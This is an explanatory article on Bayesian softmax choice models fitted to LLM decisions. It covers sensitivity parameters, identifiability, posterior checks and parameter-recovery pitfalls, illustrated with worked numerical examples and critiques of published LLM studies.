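# Parameter recovery, interval coverage and simulation-based calibration for Bayesian choice models of LLM behaviour

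## Choice models fitted to LLM decisions, and what their posteriors claim

A choice model is a formula that gives the probability of each available option as a function of unknown parameters. Economists and psychologists fit such models to people's decisions to estimate traits they can't observe directly, such as a person's attitude to risk or speed of learning. Researchers now fit the same models to the decisions of large language models (LLMs). A Bayesian fit yields a probability distribution over the possible values of each parameter, and researchers read that distribution as a measurement of the LLM. Parameter recovery, interval coverage and simulation-based calibration all use simulated data to test whether the fitting method can support that reading.

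For example, an LLM plays a claims analyst. It reads short assessments of two to four insurance claims and picks one to send to two fraud investigators. In the best outcome, both investigators think the claim deserves investigation; in the middle outcome, only one does; and in the worst, neither does. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which asks only for the number of the chosen claim. The LLM makes this choice a few hundred times with different sets of claims.

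This task has no answer key for judging the LLM's choices, and building one would mean asking experts, who are expensive and disagree with each other. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, instead seeks one number for how closely the choices follow expected utility, whatever the LLM's beliefs and values. An option's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. "Subjective" means that the probabilities are the decision maker's own.

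### The softmax choice rule

That number is the sensitivity, α, in the softmax choice rule. If option r has value V(r), the probability of choosing it is

$$P(\text{choose } r) = \frac{\exp(\alpha V(r))}{\sum_{j} \exp(\alpha V(j))},$$

where the sum runs over the options on offer. Suppose three claims have values 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. The rule then gives these probabilities:

| α | Claim worth 0.70 | Claim worth 0.60 | Claim worth 0.40 |
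|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.280 |
| 5 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| 20 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |

At α = 0 choice is random, and as α grows the best claim takes nearly all the probability. For any two options, the log-odds equal α times the difference in value, so α is the change in log-odds per unit of value. The middle column rises before it falls because, as Helzner proves, an option gains probability as α grows for as long as its value exceeds the average value weighted by the choice probabilities. Raising α therefore always makes the best option more likely, but it doesn't immediately make every other option less likely.

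### From a claim's features to a choice

The values in the table were assumed. In the model that Helzner fits, the corresponding values are expected utilities, which are computed from two further sets of parameters.

Each claim enters as a list of numbers, its feature vector w. In the insurance task the LLM first writes an assessment of each claim, an embedding model turns that text into a long vector, and a standard statistical reduction shortens the vector to 32 numbers. A matrix of belief weights, β, turns the features into probabilities of the three outcomes:

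$$\psi = \text{softmax}(\beta w).$$

This is the same softmax formula, applied to outcomes instead of options and without α. Helzner (2026), in *Concrete Implementation*, gives a small example with two features, w = (0.8, −0.3), and a β with rows (1.2, −0.5), (0, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.3). Multiplying β by w gives scores of 1.11, −0.24 and −0.73, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11 for the worst, middle and best outcomes.

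The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The utility increments, δ, are the gaps between successive utilities. They are non-negative and sum to 1. With δ = (0.6, 0.4), the three utilities are 0, 0.6 and 1, and the claim's expected utility, η, is 0.18 × 0.6 + 0.11 × 1, or about 0.22.

A second claim has features (−0.5, 0.4). The same β gives it outcome probabilities of about 0.13, 0.39 and 0.48, and the same δ gives it an expected utility of about 0.71. Under the choice rule, softmax(αη), the LLM picks the second claim with probability 0.62 when α = 1 and 0.92 when α = 5.

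α has meaning only relative to the 0-to-1 utility scale. Without that fixed scale, doubling every utility difference and halving α would give exactly the same choice probabilities, as Helzner (2026) explains in *From the Abstract Model to a Stan Implementation*. More substantively, the model assumes that one β applies to every claim and that a claim has the same expected utility in every problem where it appears. Under these assumptions, any inconsistency in the LLM's choices can come only from the randomness of the softmax.

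Other studies keep the softmax but change its inputs. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fits a model with four parameters (learning rate, choice consistency, outcome sensitivity and loss aversion) to the choices of LLMs and people in a card-gambling task. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) has three LLMs choose repeatedly between two options with unknown reward probabilities. In its model, the value of the chosen option moves towards each new reward by a fraction of the difference between them, and this fraction is the learning rate. A softmax with an "inverse temperature" (the counterpart of α) then turns the values into choice probabilities.

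### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The researcher observes choices and wants parameters, so the calculation has to run backwards. Bayesian inference does this with three ingredients. The prior is a probability distribution over the parameters that the researcher sets before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the observed choices, as a function of the parameters. The posterior is the distribution over parameters once the data are in, and Bayes' rule says that it is proportional to the product of the other two:

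$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(y)}.$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, y for the choices, and p(y) is a constant that makes the total probability 1.

Suppose the values of the three claims in the table are known, and α can only be 1, 5 or 20, with prior probability one third each. In ten presentations, the LLM picks the best claim eight times and the middle one twice. The likelihood for α = 20 is 0.879⁸ × 0.119², and the other two are calculated the same way. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives posterior probabilities of 0.008 for α = 1, 0.147 for α = 5 and 0.845 for α = 20. With only ten choices, the prior still matters a good deal. A researcher who had started from a prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have ended with 0.04, 0.33 and 0.63.

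In the real model, α can take any positive value, and β and δ are also unknown. Helzner's default prior for α is lognormal, with median 1 and about 90% of its mass between 0.19 and 5.18. Each entry of β has a standard normal prior, and every possible spacing of the utilities is equally likely. The posterior covers all these parameters jointly, so it can account for different parameters explaining the same choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about an LLM's preferences and the parameters for how it turns them into choices. That study averages over the other parameters to get a posterior for the preferences alone, so this posterior includes the uncertainty about those parameters.

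A prior predictive check tests whether a prior is sensible by drawing parameters from it, simulating choices from them, and seeing whether the simulated behaviour is plausible. In Helzner (2026), *Probing the SEU Model*, simulated choosers under the default prior pick the option with the highest expected utility in 12% to 92% of problems, so the prior allows both near-random and highly sensitive behaviour. For the insurance task, the same check supported a prior with a median near 20, under which simulated choosers pick the best option about 78% of the time. Helzner acknowledges that this target is a judgement of what is plausible and isn't derived from anything.

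Researchers usually report a posterior through a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. In one condition of the insurance task, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* gives α a posterior median of 57.0 and a 90% credible interval from 38.6 to 89.7. If two claims differ in expected utility by 0.05, the LLM picks the better one with a probability of 0.87 at the bottom of that interval and 0.99 at the top. These are strong claims about the LLM's choices, given that nobody has observed its utilities.

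### How the computer gets the posterior

The posterior for a model like this one cannot be written as a formula, so software such as Stan, a programming language for statistical models, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC takes a long random walk through the possible parameter values, designed to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability over time. The researcher keeps the visited points, or draws, and computes medians and intervals from them. Helzner's main fits run four separate walks (chains) and keep 1,000 draws from each.

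Three diagnostics are routine:

- R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Values above about 1.01 suggest that the chains have not settled on the same distribution.
- The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the correlated draws of the chains.
- A divergent transition is a step at which the sampler's numerical approximation breaks down, often because the posterior is sharply curved there, and many of them suggest that the walk is missing part of the posterior.

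These checks can show that a sampler is working poorly, but not that it is sampling from the wrong posterior. If a programmer types a minus sign where a plus belongs in the likelihood, all four chains may still converge to the same distribution, but it will be the posterior of a different model from the one intended.

### Why the posterior needs checking

An LLM's true sensitivity, α, is never observed, so researchers cannot check an estimate of it the way they can check a thermometer in boiling water. However many real choices they collect, they cannot determine whether the interval from 38.6 to 89.7 contains the true value.

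Knowing an LLM's sampling temperature is not enough to determine α. An LLM writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a softmax over raw scores, and the user can set the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proves that this rule is exactly a random-utility model, in which the chooser takes the option with the highest sum of utility and random noise. The raw scores act as the utilities, and the temperature sets the scale of the noise. But α measures how choices respond to expected utilities on a 0-to-1 scale, and the raw scores need not correspond to those utilities.

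With simulated data, by contrast, the true parameter values are known. The researcher chooses values for α, β and δ, uses the formula to generate choices, fits the model to those choices alone, and compares the estimates with the true values. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) point out in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* that, except in simple special cases, simulation is the only way to learn how much uncertainty a method should report.

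A precise posterior can mislead if the model is wrong, as a result from Wang and colleagues suggests. They capped the inverse temperature at 5, and when both options gave a reward a quarter of the time, the posterior means for the groups of runs fell between 4.9984 and 4.9991. They interpret this as over-determinism, though they add that richer models may show whether the estimates reached the cap because the LLMs are deterministic or because the model is wrong. The second explanation is plausible. A player who sticks with one option will come to value it at around 0.25 and the untried one at 0, and at an inverse temperature of 5 the model then gives the favoured option a probability of only about 0.78. But under the least random setting, two of the three LLMs switched after only 3% of losses. The cap probably determined the estimate, so its precision is little evidence of how deterministic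 the LLMs are.

### Five questions about one posterior

"Is this estimate any good?" bundles together at least five questions, and each has its own check:

1. Is the parameter identifiable, so that unlimited data would pin it down? This calls for a mathematical analysis of the model and the design.
2. Has the software computed the posterior correctly? The check is simulation-based calibration.
3. Are the intervals calibrated, so that 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time? A coverage study measures this.
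4. Is the posterior narrow enough to be useful? Parameter recovery addresses this, together with measures of interval width and contraction (how much narrower the posterior is than the prior).
5. Does the model fit the LLM? The usual check is a posterior predictive check.

This division is slightly finer than the one in the literature. Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth (2019), in *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science*, ask whether a model agrees with expert knowledge, whether the computation is faithful, whether the design lets the model recover its parameters, and whether the model captures the data. Their question about recovery covers both identifiability and precision. Separating the two is useful because a parameter that could be identified with infinite data may still be estimated very imprecisely from 300 choices.

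A method can also be well calibrated without being useful. If the true parameters come from the prior, a researcher who ignores the data and reports the prior every time will produce 90% intervals that contain the true parameters 90% of the time. Bürkner and colleagues therefore ask for sharpness as well, preferring the well-calibrated method with the narrowest intervals.

Of the five questions, only the one about fit needs the LLM's actual choices. In a posterior predictive check, the researcher draws parameters from the posterior, simulates new choices, and compares them with the real ones on some summary, such as how often the LLM picked the option with the highest predicted probability. A large mismatch means the model is missing something. A match is weaker evidence, because the check covers only the summaries the researcher chose, and *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) adds that a wrong model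 can pass by overfitting the data.

Even when the model fits well, a low α may not mean low sensitivity. Helzner notes that it could also come from an LLM that maximises something other than expected utility, has preferences that shift during the session, or chooses with randomness that does not follow a softmax. Simulations from the model cannot be used to distinguish these explanations from low sensitivity, because every simulated chooser follows the softmax rule.

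## What choice data can reveal in principle

Researchers can use algebra to determine whether a parameter is identifiable, meaning that someone who knew the exact probability of every choice could work out its value. If it isn't, collecting more choices won't help, and if the posterior favours a single value, that is partly because of the prior.

### Choices fix only a product

The softmax denominator is the same for every option in a menu, so it cancels from the ratio of two probabilities and leaves the familiar log-odds:

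$$\frac{P(r)}{P(s)} = \frac{\exp(\alpha \eta_r)}{\exp(\alpha \eta_s)}, \qquad \log \frac{P(r)}{P(s)} = \alpha(\eta_r - \eta_s).$$

These log-odds determine every choice probability in the menu, so even unlimited choices reveal only the products α(η_r − η_s). For example, α = 10 with a gap of 0.2 in expected utility and α = 20 with a gap of 0.1 both give a product of 2. In either case, the LLM picks the better of two options with probability 0.88.

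Part of this freedom comes from the scale of utility, which the model fixes by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. This prevents larger utilities from being offset by a smaller α. It also rules out shifts, such as adding 3 to every utility, which would change no choice because the 3 cancels when one utility is subtracted from another.

Other models need a convention for the same reason. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimates reward weights and a choice temperature from pairwise comparisons and requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* values an investment portfolio at its expected return minus a penalty for risk, so the unit of value is one percentage point of return.

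Helzner proves that, once the scale is fixed, α is identifiable given η. If the expected utilities are known, and the LLM faces at least one menu in which they are not all equal, only one positive α is compatible with the choice probabilities. The proof uses the log-odds above, which differ for different values of α whenever two options have different expected utilities. But η is not identifiable given α = 0, because choice is then random whatever the options are worth and reveals nothing about beliefs or utilities.

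The proposition takes η as known, but in practice the researcher has to infer it from the same choices.

### Beliefs and utilities trade off inside η

An expected utility combines probabilities with utilities, and choices depend only on the result. The first claim in the earlier worked example had outcome probabilities of 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11 and, with a middle utility of 0.6, an expected utility of 0.218. Suppose instead that the middle utility is only 0.3 but the LLM's probabilities are more optimistic, at 0.656, 0.18 and 0.164. The expected utility is then 0.18 × 0.3 + 0.164, which is again 0.218, so no choice involving this claim could distinguish the two accounts.

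The trade-off is harder to sustain with many claims because the model applies one β to all of them, and a β that compensates for the wrong utilities on one claim may not do so on the next. How much the additional claims help depends on how flexible β is relative to the number of claims.

Some of the entries in β are redundant. The claim in the worked example has features (0.8, −0.3), so adding the vector (1, 2) to every row of β raises each of its three scores by 1 × 0.8 + 2 × (−0.3) = 0.2. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the outcome probabilities stay the same, as they would for any vector and any claim. With K outcomes and D features, choices depend on at most (K − 1) × D independent combinations of the K × D entries in β.

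Helzner keeps all the entries of β in the model and relies on their normal prior, which favours values near zero, to determine the redundant ones. The posterior for a single entry therefore has no meaning on its own, but the differences between rows and the outcome probabilities they imply can be interpreted.

### Counting contrasts

The portfolio study is a simpler case of the counting problem. It has two unknowns, a scale κ and a risk penalty b. The log-odds between two portfolios are κ × (the difference in expected return − b × the difference in risk), where risk is the average squared return. One menu offers a choice between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The differences are 7 in expected return and 419 in risk, so the log-odds are κ(7 − 419b). They are about 2.66 both when κ = 0.5 and b = 0.004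 and when κ = 1 and b = 0.01035. Adding menus with the same ratio of return difference to risk difference would not separate these two pairs of values, but one menu with a different ratio would. The design needs as many independent contrasts as there are unknowns.

For β, the contrasts are the differences in expected utility between options. A design with R options has at most R − 1 independent ones, because all the others follow by addition and subtraction. Helzner counts them with α and δ taken as known:

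| Design | Options | Outcomes | Features | Unknowns in β | Independent contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small simulated design | 15 | 3 | 5 | 10 | up to 14 |
| Insurance claims, LLM | 30 | 3 | 32 | 64 | 29 |
| Urn gambles, LLM | 30 | 4 | 32 | 96 | 29 |

Helzner's other LLM task uses urn gambles with payouts of $0 to $3. Having enough contrasts is necessary to determine β but not sufficient, because some of them might respond to β in the same way. Helzner therefore calculates how each contrast changes when each free entry of β changes slightly, and finds the rank of the resulting matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the contrasts can move. In the small design, the rank was 10 at each of 20 values of β drawn from the prior. β is therefore locally identifiable at those values, meaning that any small change to it, other than the redundant row shifts, changes at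 least one choice probability. In the LLM designs, the rank was 29, far short of the 64 or 96 needed, so no number of choices among those 30 options could determine β.

This also means that choices alone can't determine α, even with utilities on a fixed 0-to-1 scale. Helzner found that with 32 features and 30 claims, β can give each claim any outcome probabilities short of complete certainty, and therefore any expected utility between 0 and 1. For any α and set of expected utilities that match the LLM's choices, doubling α and halving every expected utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and some β will produce the halved values.

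In the LLM designs, choices alone set a minimum for α but no maximum. A gap in expected utility can't exceed 1, so α must be at least as large as the largest log-odds. Above that minimum, the estimate of α depends on the prior on β, which makes some gaps more plausible than others. Under Helzner's priors, the median gap between the best and worst options in a menu is about 0.18 to 0.20 for the insurance task, 0.10 to 0.12 for the urns and 0.52 for the small design. The posterior for α can still be much narrower than its prior, because the prior on β constrains the typical gap across 30 claims fairly tightly, but the estimate then comes partly from the researcher's assumption about gaps.

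Helzner accepts the general point, noting that the spread of η can trade off against α, and treats the good recovery of α in simulations as specific to the priors and designs used, not guaranteed by the proposition.

### Lotteries with stated probabilities

One way to remove the trade-off is to offer options whose probabilities the researcher states. The expected utilities of these options depend on δ but not on β, because the LLM does not have to form its own beliefs about the outcomes.

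*Adding Risky Choices*, a tutorial on Helzner's model, gives an example with three outcomes. The LLM chooses between the middle outcome for certain and a coin flip between the best and the worst. The middle outcome has utility u, and the coin flip has expected utility 0.5. If the LLM always maximised expected utility, a single choice would show whether u was above or below 0.5.

If an LLM follows the softmax rule, its choices between the certain middle outcome and the coin flip reveal the log-odds α(u − 0.5), which depend on two unknowns, α and u. A second menu can separate them by offering the best outcome for certain against the same coin flip, because the utility gap there is 0.5 whatever the value of u. Suppose the LLM chooses the certain best outcome 92.4% of the time. The log-odds are then 2.5, so α = 5. If it chooses the certain middle outcome over the coin flip 62.2% of the time,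 the log-odds for that menu are 0.5. Dividing by 5 gives u − 0.5 = 0.1, so u = 0.6 and δ = (0.6, 0.4).

Helzner proves the general result for K outcomes. The design needs at least K lotteries whose probabilities differ in K − 1 independent directions, and menus that connect the lotteries to one another, as the coin flip does here. Under these conditions, lottery choices identify α and δ together. Helzner checked that the 15 lotteries in the simulated design meet the condition on directions.

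Applying the α estimated from lotteries to insurance claims assumes that an LLM responds equally sharply to expected utility whether the probabilities are stated or it has to judge them itself, which could easily be false. Even if α and δ are known, designs like the LLM ones have too few contrasts to determine β. Neither of Helzner's LLM tasks includes lotteries of this kind. Even for the urns, the model uses features from an embedding of the LLM's written assessment, never the urn's actual composition.

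### When the LLM always takes the best option

Identifiability assumes the researcher knows the choice probabilities exactly. Real data are finite, which causes a particular problem when choices are very consistent.

Suppose that an LLM faces 30 problems, each with two options and a known gap of 0.2, and takes the better option every time. The likelihood of this record is the probability of one correct choice raised to the power of 30:

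| α | Probability of the better option | Likelihood of 30 out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.00008 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.982 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.99995 | 0.999 |
| 100 | above 0.99999 | 1.000 |

The data are strong evidence against an α of 5 but almost no evidence against any value above 20. The likelihood keeps rising with α, so no value fits best. Statisticians call the same problem "complete separation" in logistic regression. A flat prior over all positive values wouldn't help, because the posterior would have infinite total mass.

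Only the prior limits α from above, and it strongly affects the posterior. With Helzner's default prior, which has a median of 1, these 30 choices give a posterior median of about 19 and a 90% credible interval from 10 to 39. With the prior for the insurance task, which has a median of 20, the same choices give a posterior median of about 32 and an interval from 16 to 86, more than doubling the upper end.

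Harder problems would make α easier to estimate. If α is 50 and the gap in expected utility is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the LLM takes the better option only 73% of the time, and its mistakes then carry information about α. But a researcher who doesn't know the LLM's expected utilities can't easily choose options that the LLM values almost equally.

As the sampling temperature approaches zero, an LLM always picks the answer with the highest raw score, so its choices show how it ranks the options but not how strongly it prefers one to another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reads the raw scores directly when an LLM's weights are public. The difference between the scores for "A" and "B" gives the log-odds of A over B at a temperature of 1, however rarely the LLM would choose B. This works when the answer is a single token that comes straight after the prompt. It is harder to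 apply to an LLM that reasons before answering, because the scores for the final answer then depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

### The estimates of 1000 in a study of reasoning LLMs

Near-deterministic choosers are common among recent LLMs. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 LLMs and 360 people to choose between pairs of gambles. They fitted a version of prospect theory, a model of risky choice in which people distort both payoffs and probabilities. It has four parameters:

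- σ bends the value of payoffs, with 1 meaning risk neutrality and higher values meaning more appetite for risk.
- γ bends probabilities, with 1 meaning no distortion.
- Two decisiveness parameters, one for gains and one for losses, play the part of α.

When the gambles stated their probabilities, the reasoning LLMs had very high decisiveness estimates. The estimates for gains and losses were 1000 and 802 for GPT-5.1, 832 and 711 for DeepSeek-R1, and 815 and 857 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For people, the estimate for gains was 96.

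Ge and colleagues restrict every parameter to between 0.01 and 1000, so the value of 1000 is a limit they set. It is also one of their optimiser's fixed starting values. They fit by minimising squared error, without a prior, so for a near-deterministic LLM the limit keeps the estimate from growing indefinitely, as a prior would in a Bayesian fit. An estimate of 1000 means that the parameter is too high to measure from these choices. The cap of 5 on inverse temperature in the two-option learning study described earlier probably had the same effect.

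At the other end of the range, the human estimate of decisiveness for losses is 0.01, the lowest value allowed, which the paper interprets as near-random choice. But its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 189, which hardly excludes anything.

Estimates inside the range may not be measurements either. Ge and colleagues computed confidence intervals by simulating 1,000 datasets from each fitted model and refitting the model to each one. For DeepSeek-R1, the 95% interval for decisiveness over gains runs from 832 to 832. Simulated choices are random, so an interval with no width can't reflect sampling error. Each refit most likely started near the original estimate and changed only σ and γ, because changing decisiveness by a few units hardly affects the fit.

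Because the data don't determine decisiveness, the estimates of the other parameters are also unreliable. For GPT-5.1, the main table gives σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, which suggests mild risk aversion. The appendix gives an interval for σ of 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes that estimate and suggests risk seeking. The more traditional version of the model, also in the appendix, gives σ = 1.33 and γ = 1.16.

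The gambles explain how this can happen. The study used only three basic pairs, each in a gain version and a loss version. The next table applies the paper's formulas to the gain versions with decisiveness at 1000, dividing payoffs by the larger prize in each pair. It shows the probability of choosing the first-named gamble over the second:

| σ and γ | 33% chance of 100 over 34% chance of 96 | 80% chance of 5,000 over a certain 3,500 | 20% chance of 4 over 10% chance of 7 |
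|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 and 0.81 | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.33 and 1.16 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

A risk-averse, a risk-neutral and a risk-seeking parameter setting all predict the same choices almost every time. An LLM that always chooses consistently reveals only which gamble it prefers in each of the three pairs, because the choice model reverses each preference in the loss version of the pair. Those three preferences can't determine σ and γ. This would explain why five versions of the Olmo 3 reasoning models, at two sizes and several stages of training, have identical estimates of 1.33, 1.16, 1000 and 1000.

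The traditional version of the model also has an exact identifiability problem. It replaces the two decisiveness parameters with one and adds a parameter for loss aversion. When all the payoffs are losses, choices depend only on the product of decisiveness and loss aversion. Ge and colleagues think this is probably why the human estimate of σ falls from 0.87 in their main model to 0.04 in this one, although both fit the human choices with the same squared error of 0.004. They warn readers about identifiability and estimates at the boundary, and advise relying on broad qualitative comparisons. These problems don't affect their main finding, that reasoning LLMs choose more consistently than conversational ones and come closer to maximising expected payoff, because it is based on the observed choice rates.

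### Identifiable and precisely estimable

A parameter can be identifiable and still be hard to estimate precisely. Suppose α is 5 and the expected utilities are known, so Helzner's proposition applies in full. With 300 choices between two options whose expected utilities differ by 0.2, the standard error of α is about 0.65. If they differ by 0.02, it is about 5.8, which is larger than α itself. The proposition covers both designs, but the second would need almost 80 times as many choices to reach the same precision as the first.

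A sensitive LLM's choices look perfect if the gaps are too wide and random if they are too narrow. The useful range of gaps depends on α, which the researcher is trying to estimate.

β and δ can also be hard to estimate even when they are identifiable. In the small simulated design, β is locally identifiable, yet Helzner recovers it poorly from realistic numbers of choices. Lotteries make δ identifiable, but in Helzner's simulations, replacing half of 50 choices with lottery choices narrowed the credible intervals for δ by less than 1%. Algebra can show that a parameter isn't identifiable, as with β in the LLM designs, but not that 300 choices are enough to estimate an identifiable one.

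## Parameter recovery experiments

Whether 300 choices are enough to estimate a parameter depends on the design, the prior and the parameter's true value. Researchers usually find out by running a parameter recovery experiment on simulated choices.

### The procedure

1. Fix the design: the problems, the options in each problem, and the features of each option. The design should match the real study, because the results apply only to the design that produced them.
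2. Choose true values for all the parameters, for example by drawing α, β and δ from the prior.
3. Simulate the choices. The computer works out each option's expected utility and choice probability, then picks an option at random with those probabilities.
4. Fit the model to the simulated choices alone, using the same code, prior and sampler settings as for the real data, and check the sampler's diagnostics.
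5. Compare the posterior with the true values.

Steps 2 to 5 make one replicate. A single replicate can succeed or fail by chance, so researchers run tens to thousands of them. They should report how many fits failed their diagnostics. If the failures cluster at high values of α, leaving them out makes recovery look better than it is.

### Measuring recovery

Suppose that four replicates give these results, with the posterior mean as the estimate:

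| True α | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |

Bias is the average error, and root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical size of an error regardless of its sign. For N replicates with true values θᵢ and estimates θ̂ᵢ,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i), \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)^2}.$$

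Here the bias is −0.175 and the RMSE is 0.46. The bias is smaller because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

Researchers often also report the correlation between true values and estimates. In this example it is 0.998, although the estimate for the highest α is 20% too low. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, which need not be the line where estimates equal true values.

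All three measures use only a point estimate. Two others describe the posterior's spread. One is the average width of the credible intervals. The other is contraction, which compares the posterior variance with the prior variance:

$$\text{contraction} = 1 - \frac{\text{posterior variance}}{\text{prior variance}}.$$

A contraction of 0 means the posterior is as wide as the prior, and a contraction near 1 means it is far narrower.

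### Why a correct estimate shrinks

A toy model shows what these measures look like when the inference is exactly right. It has one unknown, θ, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. The single observation, y, equals θ plus normal noise of variance 1. Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior with mean y/2 and variance 1/2. The prior and the observation carry equal information, so the posterior mean lies halfway between 0 and y.

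If θ = 2, y averages 2 and the posterior mean averages 1. This pull towards the centre of the prior is called shrinkage. The bias at any true value is −θ/2, so on average the posterior mean is too low when θ is positive and too high when θ is negative. The bias averages to zero over the prior.

This looks like a fault only to someone who knows that θ is 2, and the researcher knows only y. Among replicates in which y is close to 2, some have a θ near 2 and almost no noise, but more have a smaller θ and positive noise, because smaller values are more common under the prior. Together, the true values in these replicates average 1, which is the posterior mean.

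A researcher could avoid shrinkage by reporting y itself, which is unbiased for every θ and has an RMSE of 1. The posterior mean has a higher RMSE of 1.12 when θ = 2, but its RMSE over the whole prior is only 0.71. Shrinkage makes estimates less accurate for unusual values of θ but more accurate for common ones.

The pull weakens with more data. After n observations the posterior mean is n/(n + 1) times their average, so with nine observations the estimate for θ = 2 averages 1.8. Unequal amounts of data can therefore distort comparisons between LLMs. If two LLMs both had θ = 2, but the first had one observation and the second had nine, their estimates would average 1 and 1.8.

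### Why a high correlation proves little

In the toy model, the correlation between true values and estimates depends on how widely the true values are spread. If their standard deviation is s, the correlation is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 1}}.$$

The next table keeps the prior, the noise and the fitting method the same and changes only s:

| Standard deviation of the true values | Correlation | RMSE |
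|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 1 (the prior) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.58 |

Spreading the true values more widely raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.95 without improving the method, and the errors more than double. The correlation rises because values that are far apart are easier to rank, while the errors grow because estimates of extreme values shrink more. A correlation of 0.95 therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the range of true values.

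A low RMSE can also be misleading. If the researcher narrows the prior to a standard deviation of 0.5 and draws the true values from it, the RMSE falls from 0.71 to 0.45, but guessing 0 every time would give an RMSE of 0.5. Contraction reveals the problem because it drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

### Recovery in cognitive modelling

Parameter recovery is an established practice in cognitive modelling, where researchers fit choice models to human choices. In *Parameter recovery for decision modeling using choice data*, Broomell and Bhatia (2014) studied it for cumulative prospect theory, a widely used version of the model of risky choice described earlier. They measured how well a set of gambles distinguishes different parameter values. In *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020) point out that these measures don't account for some parameter values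 being harder to recover than others.

Wilson and Collins (2019) made parameter recovery one of their *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. Their example is a learning model with a learning rate and an inverse temperature, the kind that Wang and colleagues later fitted to LLMs. They simulated 1,000 learners, each making 1,000 choices between two slot machines that paid out 20% and 80% of the time. The estimates agreed fairly well with the true values, but the inverse temperature was harder to recover when it was very low or very high.

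Wilson and Collins say that a weak correlation or a significant bias suggests either a bug or an experiment too small for the model. In their experience, a bug is fairly likely. They fit by maximum likelihood, which uses no prior. In a Bayesian fit, the prior pulls estimates inwards, so some bias at the extremes is normal. The researcher has to judge whether that bias is about as large as expected given the prior and the amount of data.

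They also recommend three checks that a single correlation coefficient can't replace:

- Plot the estimates against the true values, because recovery may work in one range and fail in another.
- Look for correlations between the estimates of different parameters. If the true values were independent, such a correlation means that the parameters are trading off against each other, and a similar correlation in real data may mean nothing.
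- When the aim is to compare groups or conditions, simulate a difference of the expected size and count how often the analysis detects it. For an LLM study, that could be a drop in α between two sampling temperatures.

Later work has sought both better designs and better fitting methods. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) examines how the options offered to participants contribute to poor identification in models that combine a curved utility function with a two-option softmax. *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models* (Guo, Roelofs and Figner, 2025) compares ways of fitting models of learning and of choices between sooner and later rewards. It recommends loss functions that give less weight to outliers when researchers fit each person separately.

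### Where the true values come from

Researchers can draw the true parameter values from the prior, set them on a grid, or take them from estimates based on real data, and each method tests something different.

Recovery experiments that draw parameter values from the prior measure average performance over the values that the researcher considered plausible in advance, but they provide little information about performance at rare values. Helzner's default prior for α puts 5% of its mass above 5.18, so 50 replicates will include only two or three values that high. In the insurance condition described earlier, the credible interval for α started at 38.6. The default prior would produce a value that high about once in 8,000 draws. Helzner uses a different prior for the insurance task and tests recovery there separately.

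With a grid, the researcher fixes the true value at each point and runs many replicates there. This exposes bias that cancels out when averaged over the prior, such as the bias of −1 at θ = 2 in the toy model. Sloman and colleagues did this for the curvature of utility in cumulative prospect theory. They simulated 100 choosers at each of three curvatures, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, all facing the same 200 random pairs of gambles. The estimates clustered most tightly around the true value at 0.8 and were much more variable at 0.2.

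This happens because small changes in curvature hardly affect choices when curvature is low. For instance, a prize of 100 has a value of 39.8 at a curvature of 0.8 but only 2.5 at 0.2. Differences in value shrink too, so choices become more random. Sloman and colleagues then selected the 200 pairs whose choice probabilities were most sensitive to curvature between 0.1 and 0.3. Estimates became more precise at curvatures of 0.2 and 0.5 but slightly less precise at 0.8. A design that works well for one LLM may therefore work poorly for another.

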